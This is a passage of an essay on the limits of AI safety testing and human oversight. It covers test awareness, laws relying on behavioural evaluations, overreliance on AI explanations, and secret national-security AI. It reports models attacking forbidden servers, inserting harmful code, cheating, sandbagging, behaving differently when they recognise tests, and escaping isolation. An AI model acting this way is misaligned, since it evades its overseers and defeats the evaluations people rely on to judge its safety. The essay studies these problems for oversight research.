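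A different task can change the result even more. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and placed a tempting server nearby that they weren't allowed to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. But the UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra in a simulated hacking challenge where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions in 60 of 499 runs, such as trying to slip harmful code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out the internet more explicitly, it still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. OpenAI acknowledges that a zero in its test doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

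### Systems that can recognise a test

The rule also assumes that the system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That is reasonable for the lender's model, which receives the same columns of figures from an auditor as from a real applicant. A frontier model receives much more context, which may reveal that it is being tested.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 (random guessing would score 0.5), and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. The benchmark measures whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

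The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they know they are being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which its author calls tentative. When peralice added a sentence telling the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, the share of runs in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

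*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large difference. A wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, so a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *SayDo* (2026), a study of models that control robots, describes a model that suspected it was being tested and thought the correct answer might be to refuse to pour a liquid. It then decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour the liquid, and did so.

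Examiners would need to know the size and direction of test awareness's effect on results to correct for it. Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company says little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

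Some evaluators have responded by claiming less. In 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high effort setting, and 50.6% at the maximum, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested. Apollo had only three days for its tests and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

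A model that appears to misbehave less may not be safer. When METR (2026) evaluated Sol, it found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had caught and reported it. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection, and it thinks tests before release could not rule this out without deep access to the company's internal systems.

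### Two systems with the same record

More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a formal argument for this. Suppose that a system can respond to signs that it is being tested, and that two systems behave identically in every situation a test covers but differently elsewhere. An examiner who sees only the test behaviour cannot tell which of the two is being tested. A pass shows that the system is one of those that behave well under test, and some of those may be dangerous.

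The proof assumes that such a pair exists, so it doesn't show how common dangerous systems are. A simulation in the same paper shows how large the difference can be. Two software agents have to cross a field of lava. Guardrails line the bridge in every test, but only half the time in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when there are few guardrails.

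| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes shortcuts when guardrails are scarce | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Each figure comes from 100,000 runs, and the more dangerous agent did slightly better in the tests.

More encouragingly, Santos-Grueiro also proves that the less information a system can get about whether it is being tested, the less its behaviour can differ between tests and real use. If nothing in the input to the lender's model separates an auditor's cases from real ones, the model cannot treat them differently. For frontier models, tests would have to resemble real use extremely closely. Even if the best possible guesser were right only 51% of the time about whether a case was a test or real use, the failure rate could still be zero in tests and 2% in use, or 2 million failures a day at 100 million daily uses.

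Varying the tests can expose some systems that behave differently when tested. Santos-Grueiro trained a small language model to give one answer when told it was being tested and another when told it was in real use. The model did this perfectly on new questions, but when the instructions were reworded without changing their meaning, it gave the intended answer only 15.9% of the time. A more capable model might depend less on exact wording.

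### What laws ask tests to prove

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that governments are starting to rely on tests for claims that tests cannot support. They distinguish four kinds of claim.

| Claim about a model | Are behavioural tests enough? | Is evidence from inside the model needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Its bias, or its sensitivity to specified changes, stays within a limit | Yes | No |
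| It has a certain capability | Yes | No |
| It has no hidden objective | No | Yes |
| It does not deceive | No | Yes |

Tests can show that a model is able to solve a problem, and an auditor can measure bias by comparing groups of applicants. But a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model with no hidden objective. Seth and Sankarapu raise the same problem for claims that a model's dangerous capabilities stay below some limit, since a model might deliberately underperform.

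Even the presence of a capability can be hard to measure if a model cheats. METR tried to estimate the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time, with length defined as the time a person would need. The estimate was about 11 hours if Sol's cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable.

Seth and Sankarapu then examined 21 laws, voluntary codes and other governance documents. The evidence each document accepts assumes a certain level of access to a model. They compared this with the access that outside evaluators such as METR routinely get, which is mostly to the model's outputs. They rated a document green if evaluators could already check its claims, amber if special arrangements could provide the missing access, and red if checking would require access that evaluators do not have at scale.

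No document was rated green throughout. Singapore's AI Verify came closest, because it mainly tests for specified properties such as bias and robustness. Part of the European Union's AI Act was rated red because it calls for the people overseeing a system to "correctly interpret" its output but doesn't define how accurate the interpretation must be or how to check it. California's SB-53 was also rated red. It requires frontier developers to report on catastrophic risks. An earlier bill, which the governor vetoed, would also have required outside safety checks and a way to shut models down.

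These ratings depend heavily on judgement. SB-53 calls for a report from developers, and Seth and Sankarapu infer that the report would mean little unless someone could verify the absence of hidden objectives. A reader who thinks the law only calls for an honest account of what the developer knows would see a smaller gap. SB-53 also has the same access code (tests plus documents) as the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, yet those rules are rated amber. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal text. They also report four red entries, but their table has three, apparently because they counted the vetoed bill twice.

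Seth and Sankarapu tested whether changing five disputed ratings would alter their conclusion, and it did not. But the conclusion depends on the premise that tests cannot verify absence, which changing the ratings does not test. That premise is well supported for models that can recognise tests. The claim that laws demand such proof is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu concede that many of these documents deliberately regulate the process, through risk management and incident reports, because certainty is impossible. Aviation regulators work similarly, but physics limits how an aircraft can fail, and nobody knows of a comparable limit for frontier models.

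They propose that laws specify what tests can establish and require different evidence for claims that a system lacks some behavior. They also propose that evaluators who already test models before release try out evidence from inside the models. In the proposed trial, a developer would make a claim, such as that its model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons, and support it with a probe, a patching experiment and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. An outside examiner would repeat the work on secure hardware and publish the result even if the replication failed.

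Seth and Sankarapu think the simpler parts are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters but not yet for the largest. They take seriously the objection that a probe could become a formality, because a developer might train a model to satisfy it. They want governments to ask for narrower claims if the trial fails, instead of accepting weak evidence.

### When checking is enough

People can sometimes trust a mathematical result without understanding how anyone found it. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much less data a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary one to answer certain questions. The Quantum Insider reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) that the startup's AI research system found the proof on the third day of a run.

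Lean, a program that checks proofs, confirmed the result. It accepts each step of a proof only if the step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The check is the same whether the author is a person or an AI system, and whether or not the author is honest. The proof's validity does not depend on experts understanding it, though Scott Aaronson's *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) reports that experts have since read and understood it.

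A checked proof avoids both weaknesses of testing. It covers every case the theorem describes, so it does not depend on a representative sample, and it cannot change when someone examines it. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means what they intended, which they can do only if they can state the requirement exactly.

Some public requirements are exact enough to prove that software meets them. Australian law tied welfare benefits to income in each fortnight, so the government could have written the entitlement as a formula and required a proof that its software followed the formula for every possible pattern of earnings. Robodebt's averaging rule would have failed that test. A regulator could also require that a higher income never lower a credit score. Anyone can prove this for the invented scorecard, but proving it for a model with a trillion weights might be impractical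 unless the lender had designed the model to guarantee it.

"Treat applicants fairly" becomes exact only when someone chooses a definition of fairness, and reasonable definitions conflict. Once a legislature has chosen one, such as similar error rates across groups, auditors can estimate whether a lender meets it. But no one has defined "hidden objective" or "manipulation" exactly enough to cover everything a chatbot might write.

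Even when engineers cannot prove how a model will behave, a society can set exact limits on what it is able to do. A bank could require a person's approval for any payment above $500 by an AI agent, and enforce this rule with ordinary software that engineers can prove correct. The limit would hold whatever the agent was trying to do, as long as the agent had no other way to move money. That condition may not hold, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around OpenAI's attempt to isolate them. Such limits also do little to prevent harm done through words, because a chatbot needs no special permission to give bad medical advice.

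### What would settle it

The most direct way to learn how far to trust tests is to compare their predictions with what happens in real use. Before releasing a model, a developer would publish the failure rates it expects and define each failure. An independent body would then count failures in real use and look for ones the developer's monitor missed. For example, OpenAI's simulation implies that Astra should receive about half as many serious flags as Sol in coding work inside the company. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started tracking the gap between tests and real use.

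Regulators could rely on tests for failures common enough to be counted if the predictions held for several generations of models, including those best at recognising tests. If the predictions became less accurate as models improved, a good test result would be weaker evidence of safety with each release. Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model, or if their proposed trial showed that internal evidence worked no better than well-designed tests.

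Neither comparison would help with a failure so serious that a society could not tolerate even one. Nobody can wait for enough disasters to measure how often they happen, and 300 million clean trials would not be enough if the model could detect that it was being tested. For those uses, a regulator would need either exact limits on what the system can do or a reason to refuse it.

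## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

An exact rule can cover payments above $500, but nobody can write one that decides every loan or parole hearing correctly. Many laws therefore rely on a person who can review the system's recommendation and reject it. Explanations are supposed to help that person notice mistakes and help the people affected contest them. Lazar and Vredenburgh argue that institutions owe people explanations. Researchers can test separately whether explanations help. In such experiments, an explanation is any display of reasons, whether or not it gives anyone a justified understanding.

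### Readable models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people find it easier to tell when a model is wrong if they can see how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw how the model calculated those predictions, for example by adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

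People who could see how a two-factor model worked were better at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who used an eight-factor model whose workings were hidden. Following either model would have made their estimates more accurate.

People who could see the model's workings were also worse at noticing a large mistake. One apartment had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the workings gave estimates closer to the model's unreasonably high price than those who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and lower prices, gave the same result.

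The researchers suspected that the extra figures distracted people from the odd layout. In the last experiment, they warned some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, and the readable model's disadvantage essentially disappeared. The disadvantage was also absent in the third experiment, in which people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model.

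The participants were laypeople judging one apartment after another. The researchers could see from reading the model that it would overvalue bathrooms, so they knew which apartments would expose the flaw. Being able to read the model also helped the doctors and computer scientists who found the asthma rule in the pneumonia data. Readability may therefore help people who examine a model more than people who use it case by case.

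### People and AI systems together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments that measured how well people alone, AI alone, and the two together performed. It reports the differences as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

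Whether people or the AI were better at the task to begin with mattered much more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One research team used the same design for several tasks. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the AI.

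If so, human oversight is least effective for systems that outperform human staff, which are the ones governments and companies most want to use. But results varied widely between experiments, and the tasks may not resemble real work. An overseer who makes slightly worse decisions on average might also still prevent a rare disaster.

### Professionals overseeing a biased system

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight partly to protect people from discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether oversight does this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done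 sums against the clock and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well.

Of the professionals, 460 decided alone and 474 got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The other 477 got advice from a model that used both and favoured men and Germans. Both models came with explanations that showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. The researchers also told the last group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

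The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model, and with the discriminatory model they favoured men. The discriminatory model also made them less likely to choose Italians.

Yet even when the model's advice clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. People can evidently reject much of a system's advice and still absorb its bias.

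Explanations and an explicit warning were not enough to prevent the bias in this experiment. The experiment cannot show whether the bias would have been worse without explanations, because everyone who had a model's advice also had them.

### Explanations written by language models

Language models can write a fluent justification for almost any recommendation. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answers, both right and wrong.

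Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar pattern among 320 people. OpenAI's GPT-4o predicted whether a student would pass a course or whether someone earned more than a certain amount, and it was right roughly 70% of the time. Participants saw either the prediction alone or the prediction with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The explanations did not significantly change participants' accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the AI more often, and much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong. The effect was small, and the type of explanation accounted for about 3% of the variation in how often people followed the AI.

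In another experiment, explanations did improve decisions. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, enough to take someone from 70% correct to 73%. But they did not help people tell good advice from bad.

Explanations can improve decisions even as they make oversight worse. Suppose an overseer handles 400 yes-or-no cases and the AI is right in 300 of them. The overseer follows 80% of its recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, and so accepts 240 good ones and rejects 20 bad ones, for 260 correct decisions. If explanations persuade the overseer to follow 90%, correct decisions rise to 280, but the overseer catches only 10 errors instead of 20.

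Explanations help people catch errors on some tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compared four kinds of support on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools.

| What people saw | Correct answers | Accepted correct advice | Recovered from wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| The answer with probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
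| The answer with an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| The answer with a language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

A likely reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains almost everything needed to check an argument about it, while a student's profile doesn't contain the grade. Even with the best explanations, people failed to recover from more than half of the AI's errors.

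### Why people miss errors

Researchers call it overreliance when people accept an AI system's incorrect output or, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds, delegate decisions to it that they should not. One cause is that people feel they understand when they do not. Kim and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may judge an explanation by how fluent it is, or trust a system because it offers one. In the used-car experiment, for example, some participants could see that the AI's assessments of a car's photographs and of its specifications agreed. This made them more likely to follow the AI's advice, although the advice was right just as often when the two assessments disagreed.

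Checking also takes effort. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people reviewing an AI's suggestions corrected them less often when a correction meant extra work. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) observed 77 people using a chatbot with false information planted in its answers. People who resisted the errors tended to read the task carefully first and work more independently after checking the answer, while those who accepted the errors kept going back to the chatbot's text.

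An overseer may not have time for such care. If a loan officer at the invented lender has to review 120 applications in an eight-hour day, she has four minutes for each. That is enough to read the model's explanation but probably not to compare it with the applicant's payslips.

Some effects of AI advice don't show up in accuracy figures. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026), recommendations led people to say yes on less evidence, although their performance stayed the same. A manager who tracked only performance would miss this change.

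Finally, an overseer who spots an error may lack the authority to correct it. In *Human-controllable AI* (2025), Liu and Xu argue that people have meaningful control only if they understand a system, have enough time to act and can change the outcome. Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals in their study, who saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The professionals also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and said they rarely learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

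The authority to overrule an AI system's recommendations helps only if people overrule the mistaken ones. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a trial in which judges followed the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool 70% of the time. Some judges do better than the algorithms that advise them, but the review also raises the possibility that racial bias explains some departures from the advice.

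### How oversight can protect a bad system

Requiring a person to review each decision can do harm if the review doesn't work. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills and other policy documents from around the world. Canada, for example, requires a person to make the final decision when federal agencies use high-risk AI. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition for some high-impact decisions if a person reviews them.

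Green finds two flaws in these policies. Most research suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. By treating human review as a safeguard, the policies also allow governments to adopt systems that might otherwise be unacceptable. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame a junior official who had little chance of catching the error.

Suppose a welfare agency's model flags 1,000 honest claimants a year, and caseworkers overturn 100 of those decisions. The other 900 people still lose their payments. The agency can say that a person approved every case, and legislators who hear this may not ask whether the agency should use the model at all.

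Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants to use an algorithm for high-stakes decisions would first have to justify it in writing and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could proceed only with democratic approval. Green does not want governments to remove the caseworkers or give up algorithms altogether. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the European Commission, similarly concluded from the experiment in Italy and Germany that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

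The results on birds and LSAT questions suggest that people can oversee some systems well, but they don't undermine Green's proposal to ask for evidence about each use. The claim that oversight rules make bad systems respectable is harder to test, because it concerns how legislatures and agencies behave.

### Designs that help

The more successful designs direct people's attention to something they can check, as the warning about unusual apartments did. In the Theta experiment, people accepted fewer wrong answers when the AI provided links to sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. Links also made people more willing to accept correct answers, though less so than explanations did.

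Other designs make people think before they accept an answer. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which withholding the AI's direct answer reduced overreliance but often slowed people down, and did not reliably improve their judgement of when to trust the AI. In one laboratory study, highlighting how confident the AI was helped people catch errors.

Explanations may also help if they address a specific problem. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that explanations about fairness led to fairer decisions in an experiment on parole. The researchers simulated both the AI's recommendations and the explanations to control the bias in each, which they acknowledge limits how far the result applies to real systems.

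The invented lender could apply these findings by asking its loan officers to make a provisional decision before they see the model's. The screen could then show the payslip next to the income figure the model used, and flag applicants who differ greatly from those in the training data.

### What citizens chose

People may want explanations for reasons that have little to do with catching errors. In February 2019, the two citizens' juries that Hatherley and colleagues cited, in Manchester and Coventry, spent five days considering the trade-off between accuracy and explanation. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports how the 36 jurors voted after hearing from expert witnesses. In each of four scenarios, they chose between a system that gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one that gave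 a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and one that was more accurate than the expert but gave almost no explanation.

| Scenario | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, expert accuracy | Almost no explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney transplants | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

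In healthcare, jurors thought accuracy mattered most because it would save lives and avoid wasting donated kidneys. One group compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment and criminal justice, jurors gave more weight to explanations, which could help people improve their prospects and help others find and correct bias.

The juries were small and disagreed about recruitment. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle option, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among all three. The organisers also told jurors to assume that more explanation meant less accuracy, which Rudin disputes for many such decisions.

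The experiments give jurors little reason to expect explanations to help a busy official find bias, though an auditor with time to study the model might do better. The jurors also hoped that people could learn from an explanation and improve their prospects. The experiments mostly did not test this, because nearly all of them studied people who use AI advice rather than people affected by the resulting decision.

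### Explanations that give no means to act

An explanation may be useful to someone affected by a decision only if they can act on it. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that most explanations of AI are too technical for the public, cover only the model and offer no way to change anything. It distinguishes nominal transparency, in which information is merely available, from effective transparency, in which its audience can understand and use it.

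In one of their examples, a tool helped workers without explaining an algorithm. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, was set up so that workers could not share information about the people who hired them. Outsiders built a tool called Turkopticon, which let workers report clients who treated them badly. Workers used it to find better jobs and to act together.

Murray-Rust and colleagues base their claim on their reading of earlier research rather than an experiment, but it fits two cases. Kyle Behm's test score was of little use to him until his father filed a complaint, and in Robodebt a court could act on what people had learned. If the lender's refusal letter lists a missed payment that never happened, the applicant needs to know who can correct the record.

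### Testing explanations on real decisions

Most research on human oversight uses artificial tasks or remains conceptual, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes. A trial in a working office would be more informative. An agency could randomly assign cases to overseers who see only the AI's recommendation, overseers who also see an explanation, and overseers who make their own decision first. The agency would then compare how many wrong recommendations each group rejected and how many right ones it kept.

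Such a trial would need nearly 400 wrong recommendations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from catching 50% of them to catching 60%. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, that would mean nearly 8,000 cases per group. The agency could use fewer cases by planting known errors, as long as it corrected any that were missed before they affected anyone.

A second trial would study the people affected. Some refused applicants would receive the main reasons for the decision. Others would receive the same reasons and the name of an official who could correct their file. Researchers would independently check the files for errors and count how many each group got corrected. If the official's name made no difference, Murray-Rust and colleagues would be wrong about the importance of having a way to act.

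If explanations helped overseers reject more wrong recommendations without rejecting more correct ones, regulators would have good reason to require them as a safeguard. If explanations only made people agree with the system more often, regulators should stop counting them as a safeguard, though institutions might still owe them to citizens. But the second trial could not include people who never learn that a system has assessed them.

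## National security: oversight when systems are both secret and opaque

People rarely learn that an intelligence agency is watching them, so they can rarely appeal. Other citizens can't check on their behalf either, because publishing how the agency finds its targets would show those targets how to hide. Society therefore delegates control, mainly to the lawyers, inspectors, legislators and judges whom the law allows to see secrets.

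In *The Double Black Box* (2025), Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former legal adviser at the US National Security Council, argues that AI is making these delegates' work much harder. The outer box is state secrecy, and the inner box is the AI that agencies are installing, which even its designers cannot follow. Her summary of the argument in Just Security, also titled *The Double Black Box*, gives the example of software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threatening activity. Outsiders cannot see what the software picks out, and the officers who can see it may not know why the software chose it.

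Officials with security clearances also see only part of what is classified. In the interview *The Double Black Box* (Rozenshtein, Deeks and Patja, 2025), Deeks explains that a government lawyer cleared for a case about nuclear secrets will not be cleared for an unrelated counter-terrorism operation.

### What each overseer would have to know

Agency lawyers have to judge whether an operation is legal, ideally before it starts. If the operation uses an AI system, they would need to know which factors the system weighs and where its training data came from, since an agency may have collected some of the data without a legally required warrant. According to the Miller Center's *Losing public law values*, an excerpt from Deeks's book, lawyers will struggle to trace data that the government's own computer scientists use, and will struggle more when a contractor trained the system. The office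 that oversees US intelligence agencies once gave the surveillance court a wrong account of how certain tools worked because it had misunderstood them, even though they were simpler tools that did not use machine learning.

Engineers may also settle legal questions without noticing. Deeks describes an experiment in which Lisa Shay and colleagues asked 52 programmers to write software that enforced a speed limit. One group followed the letter of the law, another its intent, and a third a detailed specification. Given the same driving data, the groups' programs issued very different numbers of tickets, because the programmers had to decide, for example, whether three seconds of speeding counted. Speed limits are among the most exact laws, and a programmer would have far more to decide when applying Congress's authorisation for presidents to use "necessary and appropriate force".

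Deeks wants lawyers involved before an agency builds or buys a system, but doubts that this happens now, partly because agencies buy so many tools from companies. Even a well-informed lawyer needs enough independence to say no. At a panel on Deeks's book, the law professor Martin Lederman said that intelligence staff now had to give the president the intelligence he wanted or lose their jobs, according to Virginia Law Weekly's *Panel Discusses Professor Deeks’s New Book, The Double Black Box*.

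Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside US agencies, usually investigate after something has gone wrong. Secrecy already makes it hard for them to establish who did what. With AI, they would also have to trace an error to the training data, the model, the contractor or the officer who trusted the output before they could hold anyone responsible. Deeks calls the result "double unaccountability". *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (Patel, 2025), a review of Deeks's book, reports that agencies' privacy and civil liberties offices have historically lacked the access and resources they need. The agencies' chief AI officers have to both promote AI and police it.

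Congress has more power than any of these officials, since it can pass laws, hold hearings and cut off funding. But it has to know there is something to investigate. As Patel explains, legislators may not find out that analysts used AI to produce a key intelligence report, or that an autonomous system played a part in killing civilians. They depend on the executive for this information, and the executive has misled them before. Congress gave President Johnson open-ended authority to fight in Vietnam after the White House falsely claimed that North Vietnam had attacked two American destroyers. Committees that do gain access to secret programmes have often had trouble understanding the technical ones. Legislators may also be reluctant to investigate, because both parties regard AI as essential to competing with China.

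Courts have to wait for somebody to sue, which is unlikely when the people affected don't know what happened to them. Judges also tend to defer to the executive on national security. The main court that doesn't have to wait for a lawsuit is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret and decides whether to authorise surveillance. Deeks expects its judges to question an agency that relies on an AI tool to show probable cause. Patel is less sure that they would ask about training data and error rates, and wants Congress to make agencies disclose both.

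Lederman asked the panel whether an accurate AI system would differ in kind from the secret methods that agencies already use. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who interviewed Deeks, suggested that a government lawyer might prefer a model trained on the laws of war to a human officer whose thoughts nobody can read. Deeks called that argument reasonable, but thought it would be very hard to build an autonomous system that anyone could be confident complied with those laws. She also pointed out that Congress can keep questioning an official whose answers seem unreasonable, which might be harder with an AI system. Lederman's question also takes the system's accuracy for granted. London's argument for trusting performance relied on trials whose results other doctors could examine, but a secret programme's results stay with the agency that wants to use it, and an innocent person whom it watches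 by mistake will probably never complain.

### Deeks's remedies

Deeks mainly proposes a framework statute, a law that sets a procedure for approving high-risk systems without listing every permitted use. The model is the US law on covert action, which Congress developed after a series of scandals. That law requires the president to personally approve each operation and, generally, to tell congressional leaders and intelligence committees beforehand.

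In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?*, Deeks (2023) worked out how the oversight of covert action could apply to AI. Before an agency used a high-risk tool, the president would sign an "AI Determination" that described the tool, named the agencies allowed to use it, and concluded that it was necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The president would notify certain committees soon afterwards and keep them informed of significant failures and changes. If that took too much of the president's time, cabinet members could sign instead.

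According to Patel, the book also proposes that Congress create a joint committee on AI and ban AI from nuclear command and control. It calls for an expert board to examine classified systems, perhaps modeled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent body within the executive branch that has access to secrets. That board has already reviewed how the agency responsible for airport security uses facial recognition. Patel supports the idea, but thinks the board would need a much broader mission and more money to cover all national security AI.

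The nuclear ban is the simplest of these measures to justify, since nobody has to understand a model to keep it away from a launch decision. Its wording would still need care, because software that interprets satellite warnings could influence a president's decision without having any authority to launch.

### Patel's objections

Faiza Patel, who co-directs a programme on liberty and national security at the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks that reporting to Congress would be an improvement. But she objects that the laws Deeks borrows from were written for separate events, such as a covert operation or the arrival of troops in a war. An AI system that supports commanders on a battlefield may run continuously, so Congress would have to decide which of its outputs merit a report.

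Suppose an agency's model scores the communications of 300,000 people every night and refers the top 0.5% to analysts. That makes 1,500 referrals a night, or about 550,000 a year. A president could approve the model and notify Congress just once. If the agency later referred the top 1%, it would double the number of people under closer scrutiny without starting anything that looked like a new operation.

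Deeks's version would require a report on "significant" changes, which might include this one, but the agency would decide what was significant. Congress could instead write specific triggers into the statute, requiring a report when, for example, the agency replaced the model, nightly referrals rose by 10 percent, or analysts dismissed more than a set share of referrals as mistakes. Legislators could understand such a report without knowing how the model worked.

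A harder problem is that the statute might not apply to this model at all. Deeks's 2023 proposal focuses on tools that could kill people, lead directly to detention or prosecution, or, if revealed, seriously damage US diplomatic or military relations. Software that only selects people for closer surveillance might fall outside these categories, even though citizens cannot check such systems for themselves.

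Patel also doubts that legislators and their staff have the expertise to evaluate what agencies tell them, or would know whether to ask for an inventory, case studies or a simulation. A joint committee with permanent technical staff, as Deeks proposes, would help, though it would have to compete with AI companies to hire them.

Even if all these measures worked, they would mostly open the outer box of secrecy. Deeks agreed with Rozenshtein that they would probably reach the inner box, the opacity of the systems themselves, only indirectly. Officials might buy systems that give explanations if they expect Congress to ask why a system chose one target over another. Congress could also refuse to fund a system until it met an accuracy threshold. But Deeks warns that a system may make up a plausible explanation. Accuracy tests are also weak evidence if the agency designs and marks them itself.

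### What a secret court has been able to publish

Experience with the surveillance court suggests that secrecy need not be all or nothing, though agencies often treat it that way. Congress required the executive to review the court's opinions for release when they contain new or significant interpretations of the law. Patel reports that the published opinions, though often partly redacted, have shown the public how certain surveillance programmes operate and whether agencies followed the rules and the court's orders.

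One of the laws the court works under, Section 702, lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, including those with people in the United States. In 2024 the government targeted nearly 300,000 people under it. The court doesn't approve each target, but it periodically reviews the programme's ground rules. Patel suggests that the court could use these reviews to examine how AI is used, and that Congress could require the release of the court's main conclusions.

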